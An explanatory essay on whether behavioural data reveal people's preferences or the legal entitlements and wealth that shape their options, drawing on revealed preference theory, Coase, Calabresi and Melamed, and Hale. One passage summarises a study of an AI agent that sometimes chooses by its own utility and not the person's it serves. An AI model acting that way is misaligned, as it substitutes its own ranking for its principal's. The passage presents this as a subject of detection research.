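# Whether observed choices reflect preferences or legal entitlements

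## What preferences, entitlements and choices are

Economists infer what people want from what they buy, and engineers who train AI systems infer it from ratings, clicks and demonstrations. A simpler example is a walker whose phone logs her routes for several years. She always goes around a certain private field. She may dislike the field because it is boggy or because the cattle frighten her. Or she may want to cross it, but the owner has a legal right to keep her out. The log would look the same in either case, and more years of logging would not help distinguish between them.

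In most recorded behaviour, people choose among options that law and social standing have already limited, and they spend money that law has helped to assign. Whether their choices reflect what they want or who holds which rights depends a good deal on what one means by a preference.

### Three uses of the word "preference"

In its thinnest use, a preference is a pattern of choice and nothing more. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Preferences* entry traces this use to the economist Paul Samuelson, who proposed in 1938 to define preference by choice and to drop mental states from the theory altogether. Economists have mostly not followed him that far. His method survives under the name of revealed preference: infer a ranking from what a person chose and what else she could have afforded. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the simplest version. Write C(B) for whatever the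 person chooses from a set of options B. Then

X ≽ Y if and only if, for some set B, X is in C(B) and Y is in B,

where X ≽ Y means that X is at least as good as Y. The preference is strict when X ≽ Y holds and Y ≽ X does not.

Let X be the lane round the field and Y the path across it. The walker's log shows that she took the lane every time. This implies a strict preference for the lane if the analyst counts the path as a member of B, the set of options open to the walker, but no ranking of the two if the path never belonged to B. The formula doesn't determine B, so the analyst must use knowledge of fences and land law to specify it.

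In ordinary speech, a preference is a ranking in a person's mind that helps to cause her choices but may not show up in them. Hausman (2023), in *Subjective total comparative evaluations*, defends this use against several critics in the philosophy of economics. On his account, preferences, beliefs and constraints jointly determine what someone chooses, so a person can pass over the option she ranks highest because she wrongly thinks it unavailable. For example, a walker might stay out of a field because she believes a faded "Private" sign, although the public may now cross it. She would like to go in and no law stops her, but her log looks the same as that of someone who hates the field.

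Hausman also requires the ranking to be total, meaning that it takes in everything the person thinks relevant to the choice, including moral commitments. Suppose the walker could cross unseen and would enjoy it, but stays out because she thinks trespass is wrong. Her total ranking puts the lane first, so the owner's right is part of her preference instead of a separate constraint on her choice. Describing the options more finely, as Hausman does for other cases, probably avoids this problem. She may prefer crossing with the owner's permission to taking the lane, but prefer the lane to crossing without permission.

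Guala, one of the critics Hausman answers, treats preferences as dispositions that depend on beliefs and can have many underlying causes, rather than as behaviour or mental states.

The remaining use concerns considered value, which is what a person would endorse on reflection as worth wanting or doing. Philosophers speak of "ideally considered" preferences, the ones a person would have after thorough deliberation, with full information, in a calm mood and without errors of reasoning. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, there seems to be no easy way to work out these preferences from the person's actual preferences and circumstances.

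In *How Are Preferences Revealed?*, Beshears, Choi and colleagues (2008) make a similar distinction between revealed preferences, the tastes that would rationalise a person's observed actions, and normative preferences, which represent her actual interests. (Interests are close to considered values but not identical, since a person may endorse sacrificing her interests.) Beshears and colleagues name five factors that make revealed and normative preferences more likely to differ: passive choice, complexity, limited personal experience, third-party marketing, and choices whose benefits and drawbacks come at different times. These factors, which don't include legal bars or poverty, concern how well people choose among the options they have, and the walker may choose perfectly well among hers.

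Whether the log reflects her preferences or the owner's rights depends on what "preference" means. If a preference is only a pattern of choice, the log shows her preference and the owner's right helps explain it, so the log can reflect both. If a preference is a ranking in her mind, the question has a true answer, but the log may not be enough to establish it. If a preference is a considered value, even a log from a country without fences could mislead, because she might cut across the field every day to save ten minutes and still think, on reflection, that she ought to leave it to the ground-nesting birds. It is safest to use "preference" only for the mental ranking of options by how much a person wants them, and to use "pattern of choice" and "considered value" for the other two meanings.

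### Entitlements and the rules that protect them

An entitlement is a legally enforced claim to use something, exclude others from it, sell it, or be compensated for its loss. *Property Rules, Liability Rules, and Inalienability* (Calabresi and Melamed, 1972) treats assigning entitlements as the first task of any legal system. When two people's interests conflict, the state has to favour one of them, or the stronger or shrewder one wins. Entitlements therefore come in opposed pairs, such as a right to make noise and a right to silence.

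Common ownership also requires the state to enforce entitlements. In one of their examples, a large man, Marshall, has grown cabbages on communal land and refuses to share them with a small man, Taney. Taney gets his communal cabbage only if the state steps in, just as a private owner would need the state to keep Marshall out of his patch. A public right to cross the walker's field would likewise need enforcing against an owner who locked people out. Her log from an open countryside would therefore also record choices made under entitlements, though different ones.

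Having assigned an entitlement, the state must decide how to protect it. Calabresi and Melamed distinguish three kinds of protection, and Taney's house can fall under all of them:

- Under a property rule, anyone who wants the entitlement must buy it at a price the holder accepts. Marshall, if he would like to live in Taney's house, has to make an offer that Taney will take.
- Under a liability rule, someone may take or destroy the entitlement on paying a value that an organ of the state has set. The government can take the house by eminent domain (compulsory purchase), whatever Taney thinks it is worth.
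- Under a rule of inalienability, the law forbids a transfer between a willing buyer and a willing seller. Taney cannot make a valid sale of the house while he is drunk.

These rules matter for anyone who infers preferences from prices, because each provides different evidence. A sale under a property rule at least shows that the holder accepted the price, though not the least he would have taken. A failed sale does not prove that the holder valued what he owned at more than the price offered. Calabresi and Melamed imagine a tract of 1,000 parcels that a nearby town would like for a park. The 100,000 townspeople would pay $100 each on average, or $10,000,000 in total, and each owner values his parcel at $8,000, or $8,000,000 in total. Everyone could gain from a sale, but if enough owners hold out for more than $10,000, hoping for a share of the $2,000,000 difference, there will be no park.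 Asking the townspeople what they would pay is no more reliable than inferring the owners' values from their demands, because some townspeople may say $50 or nothing in the hope that others will pay.

Compulsory purchase removes the hold-out problem and replaces the holder's own valuation with an official's estimate. Taney says his plot is worth $12,000 to him, but several neighbours sold identical plots for $10,000. He may be bluffing, or he may be attached to the place. The state pays what the land is worth "objectively", knowing that this may be more or less than it is worth to him. An inalienable entitlement has no lawful price, and an observer cannot infer from the missing price whether anyone would have sold it. The same object can be covered by two rules at once. A society that forbids people to sell a kidney will probably still compensate a person who loses one in a car accident.

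### Social rank

Social rank is a person's standing relative to others in income, status or group membership. It can make an option unavailable even when no statute forbids it.

Even among equals, manners can keep people from choosing what they want in small matters. In an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Erna, a dinner guest, politely leaves the last apple in the fruit basket, though no law stops her from taking it and she would have taken it if there had also been an orange. Now suppose that the walker's field is common land that the village's leading families have always used, and that the walker is a farmhand's daughter. She has every legal right to walk there, but people would stare and her father might lose his job, so she stays out as reliably as if the field were fenced.

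Calabresi and Melamed suppose in a footnote that, without a state, individuals would probably still agree on rules of behaviour, and that the resulting sense of obligation would make people follow them even if no dominant force compelled them to. They also mention "caste preferences" among the widely accepted views about who should be richer that guide some societies in assigning entitlements, so social rank can become law. Where it has not, nobody can sell it or sue to enforce it, and no document records it. A researcher can look up the law of trespass, but needs other evidence to find out who would have been stared at for entering.

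### Choice sets, prices and defaults

A person's choice set contains the options actually open to her. It can differ from the set she believes she has and from the set an analyst writes down. Her budget, the money she can spend, limits her choice set. Someone with £20 left for the month cannot buy a £25 concert ticket. No law forbids her to attend, but the hall has the right to turn away people without tickets. A good's market price is the amount it actually sells for.

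Willingness to pay is the most a person would give to obtain something she does not hold. If the owner of the field sells day permits at £5, a walker who would pay up to £8 buys one and a walker who would pay only £3 does not. The sales ledger records £5 for the buyer, which shows only that she values the permit at £5 or more. Willingness to accept is the least a person would take to give up something she does hold. If the walker has a legal right of way and the owner wants to buy her out to plough the field, her willingness to accept is the smallest sum for which she would give up the path. Which measure applies to the same walk depends on who holds the right. Her willingness to pay is limited by the money she can raise, but her willingness to accept is not, and in practice the two often differ widely.

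A default is the outcome that applies if a person does nothing, though she may choose otherwise. In organ donation, a person who does nothing is a non-donor under an opt-in system and a donor under an opt-out system. *Beyond Standard Defaults* attributes part of the effect of defaults to saved effort, since a person who keeps the default need not search or compare. *Nudging to donate organs* examines another explanation, that people read the default as official advice. Some of them may have no settled ranking of donating and not donating, and would be registered as non-donors in an opt-in country and as donors in an opt-out one, so it would be a mistake to infer a preference from either register.

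### How entitlements get into behavioural data

There are three routes, and they do different damage.

Entitlements limit the options people can choose from, as they do for the walker and the person with £20. An option may be missing from the record of choices because nobody wanted it or because the chooser could not have it.

Prices give more weight to richer people's preferences, and legal entitlements help determine who is rich. Suppose two people bid for one concert seat. One has an income of £200,000 a year and stops at £90; the other has £15,000 and stops at £60. The richer bidder gets the seat. The auction shows who would pay more, but that is a poor guide to who wanted the seat more, since the losing bid was about nine times as large a share of the bidder's income. Another of Calabresi and Melamed's examples shows how entitlements affect wealth. Taney likes noise and Marshall likes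 silence. If the law entitles Taney to make noise, Marshall has to buy silence from him, which leaves Taney richer and Marshall poorer than the opposite rule would. If wealth affects how much each man would pay, the two rules lead to different amounts of noise. This is true even when bargaining costs nothing and the parties, according to the Coase theorem, reach an efficient outcome under either rule.

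Finally, entitlements may shape what people come to want. A walker who grew up beside the fence may never have wanted to cross it. Philosophers and economists call a preference adaptive when a person forms it by adjusting to the options she has. Scholars disagree about how often this happens. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy lists models in which imitation, parents, habit or the discomfort of holding conflicting attitudes changes what people prefer. By contrast, it reports, the economists George Stigler and Gary Becker argued in 1977 that stable preferences, together with changes in prices and incomes, can explain much of what looks like a change of taste, including addiction and fashion. If they are right, many apparent changes in what people want really reflect limited options or unequal incomes.

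The distinction matters for correcting such data. When an option is unavailable, people usually still have a preference about it that the data don't show, and making the option available might reveal it. Unequal wealth can distort the total without changing anyone's preferences. But when people's preferences have adapted to a restriction, even a perfect measurement of those preferences would still reflect the restriction.

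Writers who have taken up the problem divide roughly into five views:

- Choices reveal preferences, provided that the observer knows what else the person could have chosen.
- Prices record legal entitlements, because what people will pay or accept depends on the rights and wealth that law has given them.
- Law and social rank shape what people want, so that even an accurately measured preference is partly their product.
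- AI systems can learn values from behaviour, by fitting a model of what people want to their choices, ratings or demonstrations.
- Behaviour is the wrong evidence of values, because what people do, even when they are free to choose, can differ from what they would endorse on reflection.

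## The view that choices reveal preferences

People who hold this view can accept that the law limits what people choose from, because an observer can usually find out what the limits are. A shopper has £10 to spend partly because of wage, tax and inheritance law, but an analyst only needs to know that she has £10 and what the shop charges. He can then work out every basket she could afford, and the one she chooses shows how she ranks it against the others.

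The walker's log doesn't undermine this view, because an analyst who knows of the owner's right leaves the path out of the walker's choice set. Differences in wealth between shoppers don't undermine it either, because the analyst compares each shopper's basket only with baskets that shopper could have bought.

### Samuelson's method and the axioms

Samuelson complained in 1938 that even modern work on demand showed "vestigial traces of the utility concept", and he proposed to start from purchases at known prices instead. Moscati (2019), in *Not a behaviorist*, disputes the common view that the young Samuelson wanted to rid economics of utility. According to Moscati, Samuelson favoured an ordinal approach from about mid-1938. In this approach, utility numbers record only the order in which a person ranks things. Purchases can be evidence of that order, but they don't show how much the person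 prefers one basket to another.

The method needs a test of whether a person's purchases fit any ranking at all. The weak axiom of revealed preference compares two baskets at a time. If someone buys one basket when she could have afforded a different one, she must not buy the second on another occasion when she could have afforded the first. The generalised axiom extends this to chains of purchases. Dziewulski, Lanier and Quah (2024), in *Revealed preference and revealed preference cycles*, state it as follows. Let x₁ be the basket bought on occasion 1, p₁ the prices on that occasion, and p₁·y the cost of basket y at those prices. Then

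x₁ R y if p₁·x₁ ≥ p₁·y, and x₁ P y if p₁·x₁ > p₁·y.

x₁ R y means that buying x₁ reveals it to be at least as good as y, and x₁ P y means that buying x₁ reveals it to be strictly better. The generalised axiom rules out any chain x₁ R x₂ R … R xₖ that ends with xₖ P x₁.

Two pairs of shopping trips show how the test works. The shopper buys only loaves and cheeses and spends £10 each time.

| Pair | Price of a loaf, a cheese | Basket bought | Cost of the pair's other basket |
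|---|---|---|---|
| First | £1, £2 | 2 loaves, 4 cheeses | £8 |
| First | £2, £1 | 4 loaves, 2 cheeses | £8 |
| Second | £1, £2 | 6 loaves, 2 cheeses | £14 |
| Second | £2, £1 | 2 loaves, 6 cheeses | £14 |

In the first pair, each time she bought one basket, she could have afforded the other with £2 to spare. Each purchase therefore reveals that she strictly prefers the basket she bought, which is a contradiction. Perhaps her tastes changed or she made a mistake. The analyst may also be wrong about her choice set. If the shop allowed only two loaves per customer on the first trip, she couldn't have bought four, and the contradiction disappears.

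In the second pair, neither basket was affordable when she bought the other. Her purchases are consistent, but they don't show which basket she prefers. A shopper with £14 on the first trip could have bought either one, so her choice would have shown which she preferred. The poorer shopper's purchases reveal less about her preferences, though they don't lead the method to a wrong ranking. Wealth therefore affects how much of a person's ranking her purchases can reveal.

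### What Afriat's theorem proves

The economist Sydney Afriat proved in 1967 that if a finite list of purchases satisfies the generalised axiom of revealed preference, there is a continuous, concave and strictly increasing utility function that ranks each basket bought at least as high as everything else the shopper could have afforded at the time. No such function exists if the list violates the axiom.

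The proof uses a set of inequalities. For each occasion t, the analyst looks for a utility level uₜ and a positive weight λₜ such that, for every pair of occasions s and t,

uₛ ≤ uₜ + λₜ pₜ·(xₛ − xₜ).

The last term is the extra cost of basket s at the prices of occasion t, and the weight converts pounds into utility. In the first pair of trips, the extra cost is −£2 both ways, so u₂ ≤ u₁ − 2λ₁ and u₁ ≤ u₂ − 2λ₂. Adding these gives 0 ≤ −2(λ₁ + λ₂), which is impossible when the weights are positive. In the second pair, the extra cost is +£4 both ways. With both weights set to 1, the inequalities hold for u₁ = 1 and u₂ = 0, and also for u₁ = 0 and u₂ = 1. One utility function that fits the purchases therefore ranks the six loaves and two cheeses above the other basket, while another ranks them below it, and repeating the same two trips would not show which is right.

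The theorem also assumes that close to any basket there is always another that the shopper would prefer, which can't be inferred from the purchases themselves. Dziewulski and colleagues point out that without this assumption every list of purchases passes the test, because someone who is indifferent between all baskets might buy anything.

Real shoppers make small mistakes. Afriat allowed for these in 1973 by asking how much of her money a shopper must have wasted for her purchases to make sense. In the first pair of trips, the conflict disappears if the analyst ignores alternatives that cost £8 or more, so the shopper's efficiency score is 0.8. Real budgets also have kinks where prices change with the quantity bought. Dziewulski and colleagues cite a version of the generalised axiom that covers such prices, and it could be applied to a law that gives each household some cheap electricity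 and charges more for the rest.

These results make the view strong on its own terms, but passing the test does not show that a shopper bought what she wanted. Suppose she always spends half her money on bread and half on cheese because her mother did. Her purchases will satisfy the generalised axiom at any prices, since this rule maximises a well-known utility function. The theorem shows that some ranking would explain her choices, but we need further evidence to show that she has this ranking in mind.

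### Prices as knowledge, and tastes held fixed

Friedrich Hayek gave a different reason for trusting prices in *The Use of Knowledge in Society* (1945). The facts that bear on the best use of a resource are scattered among many people, and no planner could collect them all. In Hayek's example, someone finds a new use for tin, or a tin mine closes. The price goes up, and people who use tin all over the world begin to economise. They don't need to know which event happened, and most never find out.

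This is a good argument that prices carry information nobody could gather by asking. The price of tin reflects what other buyers will give up for it, which depends on both how useful tin is to them and how much they have to spend. That combined information is enough for Hayek's purpose, which was to explain how people who know very little coordinate their plans. But an observer cannot tell from the price alone how badly each buyer wants tin, because the price does not separate usefulness from ability to spend.

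George Stigler and Gary Becker would separate them by assuming that tastes are stable over time and similar between people. They apply this assumption even when someone who has listened to a lot of music comes to listen to more of it, which looks like a change of taste. They say that her taste is the same as before, and that she listens more because her past listening has made her better at appreciating music, so each hour yields more appreciation.

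Their approach keeps economists from explaining every puzzle by saying that people's tastes changed. But nobody can directly observe the price of musical appreciation, and an analyst who may infer such prices freely can fit them to almost any behaviour. The approach also creates a problem for the view that choices reveal preferences. If everyone has much the same tastes, differences in people's choices are evidence about their prices, incomes and skills, all of which entitlements help determine.

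### The Coase theorem

The law also decides who must pay whom when neighbours' activities conflict. The Coase theorem states conditions under which the way they use their land would still reflect what the land is worth to them more than it reflects the law. The theorem comes from *The Problem of Social Cost* (Coase, 1960), in which a rancher's cattle stray onto a farmer's unfenced land. One steer destroys 1 ton of crops a year, two destroy 3 tons, three destroy 6 and four destroy 10. The crop sells for $1 a ton, and a fence would cost $9 a year.

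Suppose that the first two steers are well worth keeping and that a third would earn the rancher $2 a year after his other costs but destroy another $3 of the farmer's crops. If the law makes the rancher pay for damage, he keeps two steers, because the third would cost him more than it earns. If the law does not make him pay, he would like to keep three, but the farmer can offer him $2.50 a year to give up the third. Both gain from the deal, since the farmer avoids $3 of damage and the rancher gives up only $2 of earnings. The rancher therefore keeps two steers under either rule. Keeping the third would cost him a payment to the farmer under the first rule and a payment from the farmer under the second, and Coase argues that the two have the same effect on his decision.

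The liability rule does change how the money is divided. When the rancher is liable, he pays the farmer $3 a year for the crops that his two steers destroy. When he is not liable, the farmer bears that $3 loss and also pays the rancher $2.50. The second rule leaves the farmer $5.50 a year worse off and the rancher $5.50 better off. The theorem concerns where a resource ends up, which is the same under both rules.

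Economists have stated the Coase theorem in many incompatible ways. *The Coase Theorem* (Medema, 2011) collects more than a dozen versions. In one, Baird adds that the initial assignment of rights affects the parties' wealth, while in another, Schwab denies that a change in the law affects the distribution of wealth between them. The two versions may concern different questions. A person who already holds a fully specified right must receive compensation if the law later takes it away, so her wealth doesn't change, but a person who was not assigned the right initially receives no compensation.

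Medema (2020), in *The Coase Theorem at Sixty*, gives four conditions for a version of the theorem that he considers valid. The parties must be rational, and bargaining must cost nothing. Those two conditions are enough for an efficient outcome, meaning that no further bargain could benefit one person without harming another. Two more must hold for the outcome to be the same whoever starts with the right. First, people's utility functions must be "uniformly affine", a form that rules out income effects, so that moving money between the parties doesn't change which outcome is efficient. The simplest case is a person whose utility is her money plus a value for the disputed resource that stays the same however rich she is. Second, wealth must not limit the valuations that people can express in the bargain.

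The condition about wealth matters most for anyone trying to learn what people want. Suppose a woman with £2,000 in savings lives beside a workshop that gives off fumes. The process that makes them earns the workshop's owner an extra £6,000, and she would not put up with them for less than £10,000. If she has a right to clean air, the extra £6,000 is not enough to buy it from her, and the air stays clean. If the owner has a right to emit, she can offer at most £2,000, and the fumes continue. Bargaining is free and neither party makes a mistake in either case, so the difference in outcome comes from the legal right. An observer who saw only the second case might conclude that she values clean air less than the owner values the process.

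Borrowing wouldn't solve this problem for her. As Medema explains, a party who is bargaining over money can borrow to pay for a deal, because the deal will earn back more than it costs, but clean air earns her nothing with which to repay a loan. The theorem works well in Coase's example because the farmer and rancher run businesses and have only money at stake. It works less well for things that people want for their own sake, especially if the people are poor and the things are important to them. The legal scholar Steven Shavell thinks that the same outcome is still likely, at least roughly, when the personal value at stake is small compared with the parties' assets. Coase later said that income effects would normally be too small to matter. That may be true of many disputes between neighbours, but Medema replies that a theorem can't be defended by saying what normally happens.

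Free bargaining is also a demanding condition. Coase calls it "very unrealistic", since people have to find each other, negotiate, draw up a contract and check that the other side keeps to it. When these steps are costly, he says, the initial rights affect the result. On Medema's reading, bargaining is free only if everyone knows everyone else's preferences, which are what an outside observer hopes to learn from the outcome. Medema treats the theorem as a benchmark and says that no real policy problem meets its conditions, so evidence about how people bargain after court judgments cannot prove or refute it. An observer can use the benchmark to identify when the use of a resource would be independent of the law, and so when he could ignore the law in interpreting that use.

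### Belief, menus and commitment

Hausman and the economist Amartya Sen object to the method even where nobody disputes the budget.

Hausman objects that people choose among the options they think they have, as the walker did when she believed the faded sign. In one of his examples, Romeo takes poison because he thinks Juliet is dead, when in fact she is alive and he could live with her. An analyst who knew Romeo's true choice set but not his beliefs would conclude that he preferred death to living with Juliet.

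Economists can reply that choices are evidence of beliefs as well as preferences. If someone makes enough choices whose results depend on the same uncertain event, an analyst can look for probabilities and a ranking that together explain them. Dziewulski and colleagues mention work by Echenique and Saito that characterises this kind of behaviour without assuming that the analyst knows the probabilities. The reply works for someone who places many bets on the same event, but Romeo chose only once. For most everyday choices, the analyst has to learn about the person's beliefs from another source, just as he does about fences and prices.

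Sen argues that the menu can change what an option is like. In an example from *Internal Consistency of Choice* (1993), an acquaintance invites you to tea, and you would rather go than stay away. If he had offered you a choice of tea or cocaine, you might have stayed away, because the offer tells you something about him. Adding an option you don't take would then reverse your choice between the other two. This breaks the usual consistency conditions, but your behavior is sensible. Sen concludes that nobody can judge whether choices are consistent without knowing what the chooser is trying to do.

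The standard reply is to describe the options more finely. Tea with an ordinary acquaintance and tea with a man who keeps cocaine in the house are different options, so the person's preference hasn't reversed. This is convincing here because most people would care about the difference. But if the analyst includes the whole menu in the description of every option, no option appears on two menus, so no choices can conflict and the axioms rule nothing out. The analyst therefore needs a view about which differences matter to the person, and can't get it from the choices alone.

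Dependence on the menu can also be useful evidence. Suleymanov (2026), in *A Revealed Preference Framework for AI Alignment*, models an AI agent that chooses on a person's behalf, sometimes according to her utility and sometimes according to its own. If the agent followed only one utility, the relative odds of its choosing either of two options would not depend on what else was on the menu. These odds generally do change with the menu when the agent mixes two different utilities, so a change shows that it is using two rankings. With four or more options, an analyst who sees only these choices can usually recover both rankings but cannot tell which one is the person's. To infer her preferences, he must know who made each choice as well as what was available.

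Sen's other objection concerns commitment, by which he means choosing something that one expects to be worse for oneself than another available option. In *Rational Fools* (1977), two boys find a large apple and a small one. The first boy tells the second to choose, and the second takes the large apple. The first complains that this was unfair. The second asks which he would have taken, and when he says the small one, the second replies that he has it. If the first boy would have taken the small apple because he enjoyed his friend's pleasure, he would have lost nothing. His annoyance suggests that he would have taken it out of politeness while wanting the large one.

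Economists can answer by counting politeness among the considerations that determine preferences, as Hausman does with moral commitments. The first boy then prefers taking the small apple to taking the large one, and his choice would reveal that preference. But it would not reveal which apple he wanted to eat, so someone who used it to decide which apples to give him would keep giving him small ones.

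## The view that prices record legal entitlements

The method of revealed preference starts from a shopper's budget and the prices in the shop. Robert Hale, a lawyer and economist at Columbia University, argued that budgets and prices come from bargains, and that what each party can get from a bargain depends largely on what the law entitles him to withhold from the other. If he was right, a change in legal rights could change a price even when nobody's wants had changed.

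### Hale's argument

*Coercion and Distribution in a Supposedly Non-Coercive State* (Hale 1923) reviews a book by the economist Thomas Nixon Carver. Carver wanted the government to prevent violence and deception, enforce contracts and do a few other jobs, but mostly to let prices direct industry. Although this plan appears to involve very little coercion, Hale replied that the state coerces people whenever it protects property.

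Carver described the protection of property as stopping other people from using force against the owner. Hale pointed out that the law also forbids them to use the property peacefully. A walker who crosses a private field and harms nothing is still trespassing. The owner can choose whether to release her from the duty to keep out, so he can charge her for the release.

Hale gives the example of a bag of peanuts that costs five cents. The buyer is paying for legal permission to eat those particular peanuts. If he refuses to pay, he must either go without or meet another owner's terms. The seller can't charge more than the buyer would lose by taking the better of these alternatives. The price therefore depends on what other sellers charge as well as on how much the buyer likes peanuts.

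Hale's larger example is a worker who owns nothing. No law forbids him to eat, but property law forbids him to eat any particular loaf without its owner's consent, and owners rarely consent if he has no money. He can't grow food or make goods to sell, because other people own the land and the machines. He can lawfully eat only if he works for an employer, so Hale concludes that property law coerces people into factory work.

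The employer is under pressure too. His customers can keep their money and his workers can leave. Hale compares wages with the feed an owner gives his horses. The owner would feed them enough to keep them fit for work even though they can't bargain. Whatever workers get beyond that minimum comes from the employer's generosity or from his fear that they will go elsewhere. On this account, high wages also result from coercion, in this case by the workers.

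Hale generalises this to almost all incomes: "Income is the price paid for not using one's coercive weapons." A person can threaten to withhold his labour, to spend his money instead of investing it, or to stay out of a risky business. He can also call on the government to keep others off his land or away from his machines. People's wages, interest, profits and rent depend on how much damage they could do by carrying out such threats, and on how well the other side could bear it.

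The law assigns only some of these powers. Hale says that it gives customers their power to withhold cash but neither creates nor destroys workers' power to withhold labour. The law still affects how useful that power is, because a worker who owns a month's food can hold out for a month, while one who owns none may have to accept the first offer.

Economists argued instead that wages reflect productivity. Carver defined a worker's productivity as the amount by which output would fall if he left and the least valuable worker took his place. Hale replied that this is also the damage the worker could do by leaving, so what Carver called productivity was really bargaining power. But if productivity and bargaining power are the same quantity, a high wage may show that a worker contributes a lot, and it need not show that the law has favoured him.

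Hale seems never to have settled the matter. In *The Economy as a System of Power and Its Legal Bases*, Samuels (1973) pieced the theory together from Hale's publications and private papers. These include a 1925 letter in which Hale says that the productivity theory is consistent with his own, because the pressure a person can exert sometimes depends on how much he can produce. Hale also accepted that forcing a wage above what the labour is worth will put people out of work. The sensible reading is that a wage reflects skill, demand and legal rights, and that an observer can't tell from the wage how much each contributes.

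### Law as the rules of a bargaining game

Most economists of Hale's time took the legal system as given and studied the market inside it. The institutional economists were an exception. One of their leaders, John R. Commons, published *Legal Foundations of Capitalism* in 1924. According to Samuels, Commons and Hale corresponded occasionally and cited each other's work.

Hale also compared prices with taxes. A smoker who buys taxed tobacco pays both the government and the seller because he would otherwise have to go without. The seller may deserve his part because he has supplied something useful. Hale held that this bears on whether the charge is justified but does not lessen the compulsion on the smoker.

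The legal scholar Duncan Kennedy restated the theory for modern lawyers in *The Stakes of Law, or Hale and Foucault!* (1991), where he compares bargaining to basketball. A lower hoop would be the same height for every player, but it would help some more than others. Similarly, a rule about strikes or trespass can apply to everyone and still change how an employer and a worker divide what they produce together.

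He distinguishes two kinds of rule. Some govern what the parties may do to each other while they bargain, such as whether workers may strike, or boycott a firm that deals with their employer. Others govern what each party can do if they don't reach an agreement, such as how much welfare the worker could claim or whether she would need a licence to drive a taxi.

A made-up case shows how both kinds of rule affect a wage. A worker and a factory owner can together produce goods worth £100 a day. If they don't agree, she can make £20 a day by grazing animals on common land, and he can make £40 a day after hiring an inexperienced replacement. They therefore make £40 more a day by agreeing than they would separately. If they always split such gains equally, her wage is £20 plus half of the £40 gain, which is £40 a day.

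Now suppose a new law allows a landlord to fence the common. Her alternative falls to nothing, the gain from agreement rises to £60, and her wage falls to £30. If the common stays open but the law bans replacement workers, the owner's alternative falls to nothing, the gain is £80, and her wage is £60. Her skill and her dislike of the work are the same in all three cases, so an observer who took her wage as a measure of either would be wrong in at least two of them.

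Kennedy applies the same reasoning to the American air traffic controllers' strike of 1981, which President Reagan broke. People usually explain the union's defeat by Reagan's popularity, the union's mistakes or the supply of substitute staff. Kennedy adds that the substitutes mattered only because the law allowed the government to use them. If the law had required employers to keep the workplace closed while they bargained, the union might have won.

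The law also affects bargains by leaving people free to harm each other. In most American states, Kennedy says, a builder may block his neighbour's light without paying her, even if her house loses much of its value. If she wants to keep the light, she has to pay him not to build. An observer who sees the wall go up and no money change hands can't infer that she didn't mind. Because the law hasn't visibly intervened, the observer may not think to look for a legal explanation.

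This is good evidence that wages and prices can depend on legal rules, but it doesn't establish how much. Kennedy says that the law is responsible for an outcome at least in the abstract sense that it could have changed it. That sense is weak, since different worker skills or weather could also have changed the outcome. He accepts that some rule changes would make little difference to how income is divided between social groups, and says that when many factors decide a close contest, it makes no sense to credit the margin of victory to any one of them. His examples are mostly thought experiments, and measuring the effect of a rule would require data from before and after it changed.

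### An economy of water and bread

A small model can at least show how large the effect might be and which data it affects. Ana spends 80% of her income on water and 20% on bread, and Ben spends 20% on water and 80% on bread. There are 100 litres of water and 100 loaves. A court gives Ana a share s of both goods and gives Ben the rest, and then they trade. Suppose there are thousands of people like each of them, so that nobody can influence the price and bargaining skill doesn't matter.

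Let p be the price of a litre of water in loaves. All the goods together are then worth 100p + 100 loaves. Ana's people own the fraction s of this wealth and spend 80% of it on water, while Ben's people own 1 − s and spend 20%. The fraction of all wealth that goes on water is therefore

a = 0.8s + 0.2(1 − s) = 0.2 + 0.6s.

Spending on water must equal the value of the water, so a(100p + 100) = 100p. Solving this gives

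p = a/(1 − a).

| Ana's share, s | Price of a litre in loaves | What Ana ends up with | What Ben ends up with |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.35 | 30.8 litres, 2.7 loaves | 69.2 litres, 97.3 loaves |
| 0.5 | 1.00 | 80 litres, 20 loaves | 20 litres, 80 loaves |
| 0.9 | 2.85 | 97.3 litres, 69.2 loaves | 2.7 litres, 30.8 loaves |

Water is about eight times as expensive in the last row as in the first because the court has given more of the wealth to the people who like water. Tastes and the supply of each good have not changed.

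In a passage that Samuels found among Hale's papers, Hale made the same point in general terms, saying that different legal arrangements would produce a different economic pattern even if people's tastes and abilities were the same. The formula for a shows why, since a is an average of the two tastes weighted by what each person owns. Carver had called spending a form of "democratic voting" with dollars. Hale objected that democratic voting ordinarily means one vote per person, and that a rich man's mild want can direct industry more than a poor man's urgent one.

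The model also supports the claim that power can affect prices in a perfectly competitive market. Economists usually say that a buyer has market power if he can move the price, and in this economy nobody can. Samuels explains that Hale's idea of power was wider and included the wealth people bring to the market. Competition stops any one of Ben's people from setting the price of water, but if together they own nine tenths of everything, the price will mostly reflect their tastes.

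All three rows are efficient, so we can't use efficiency to decide which one shows what people really want. The Coase theorem doesn't help either, because moving wealth between Ana and Ben changes which use of the water is efficient. Ana gets about 31 litres when she is poor and 97 when she is rich.

When the price of water is 0.35 loaves per litre, Ana and Ben would each give up about a third of a loaf for one more litre. This is true even though Ana likes water far more than Ben does, relative to bread, because each of them trades until an extra litre is worth exactly its price, given what he or she already has. An observer who sees only the price can therefore learn what they would give for a little more water, but not how their tastes differ.

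He may not even learn whether their tastes differ. If both Ana and Ben spent half their income on water, a would be 0.5 and the price would be 1 no matter how the court divided the goods. A price of 1 could therefore come from a society whose members have opposite tastes and equal wealth, or from one whose members have the same tastes and very unequal wealth.

Ana spends 80% of her income on water in every row of the table, so anyone who sees her household receipts can tell that she is the one who likes water. The model therefore gives little reason to doubt that a person's choices reveal her preferences once we know her budget. It gives much more reason to doubt that we can infer a society's wants from its prices or total sales. In the first row, Ben buys more than twice as much water as Ana, and a shopkeeper who looked only at litres sold might think he likes water more.

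The receipts are this clear only because Ana's budget shares don't depend on her wealth. Suppose instead that Ana and Ben have identical tastes, and each buys up to 20 loaves of bread first, then splits any remaining money equally between bread and water. If the court divides the goods equally, water costs 0.6 loaves a litre, and both spend 37.5% of their income on it. If Ana gets only a tenth of the goods, she can't afford 20 loaves, so she spends everything on bread and Ben buys all the water. The price rises only slightly, to about 0.64. Judging by the receipts, Ana now seems to have no interest in water, but she buys none because she is poor. Economists can infer tastes from prices and household spending, but only if they observe the same household, or similar ones, at different levels of wealth.

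Because prices depend on legal rights, officials also have trouble using prices to decide what those rights should be. Hale gives the example of a commission that regulates a railway and must decide how much of the shared costs each kind of traffic should bear. The commission can't base this decision on the market value of each service, because those values will depend on what it decides. Similarly, a court that wanted to give the water to whoever valued it most could not settle the matter by consulting the price of water, because that price already depends on who owns what.

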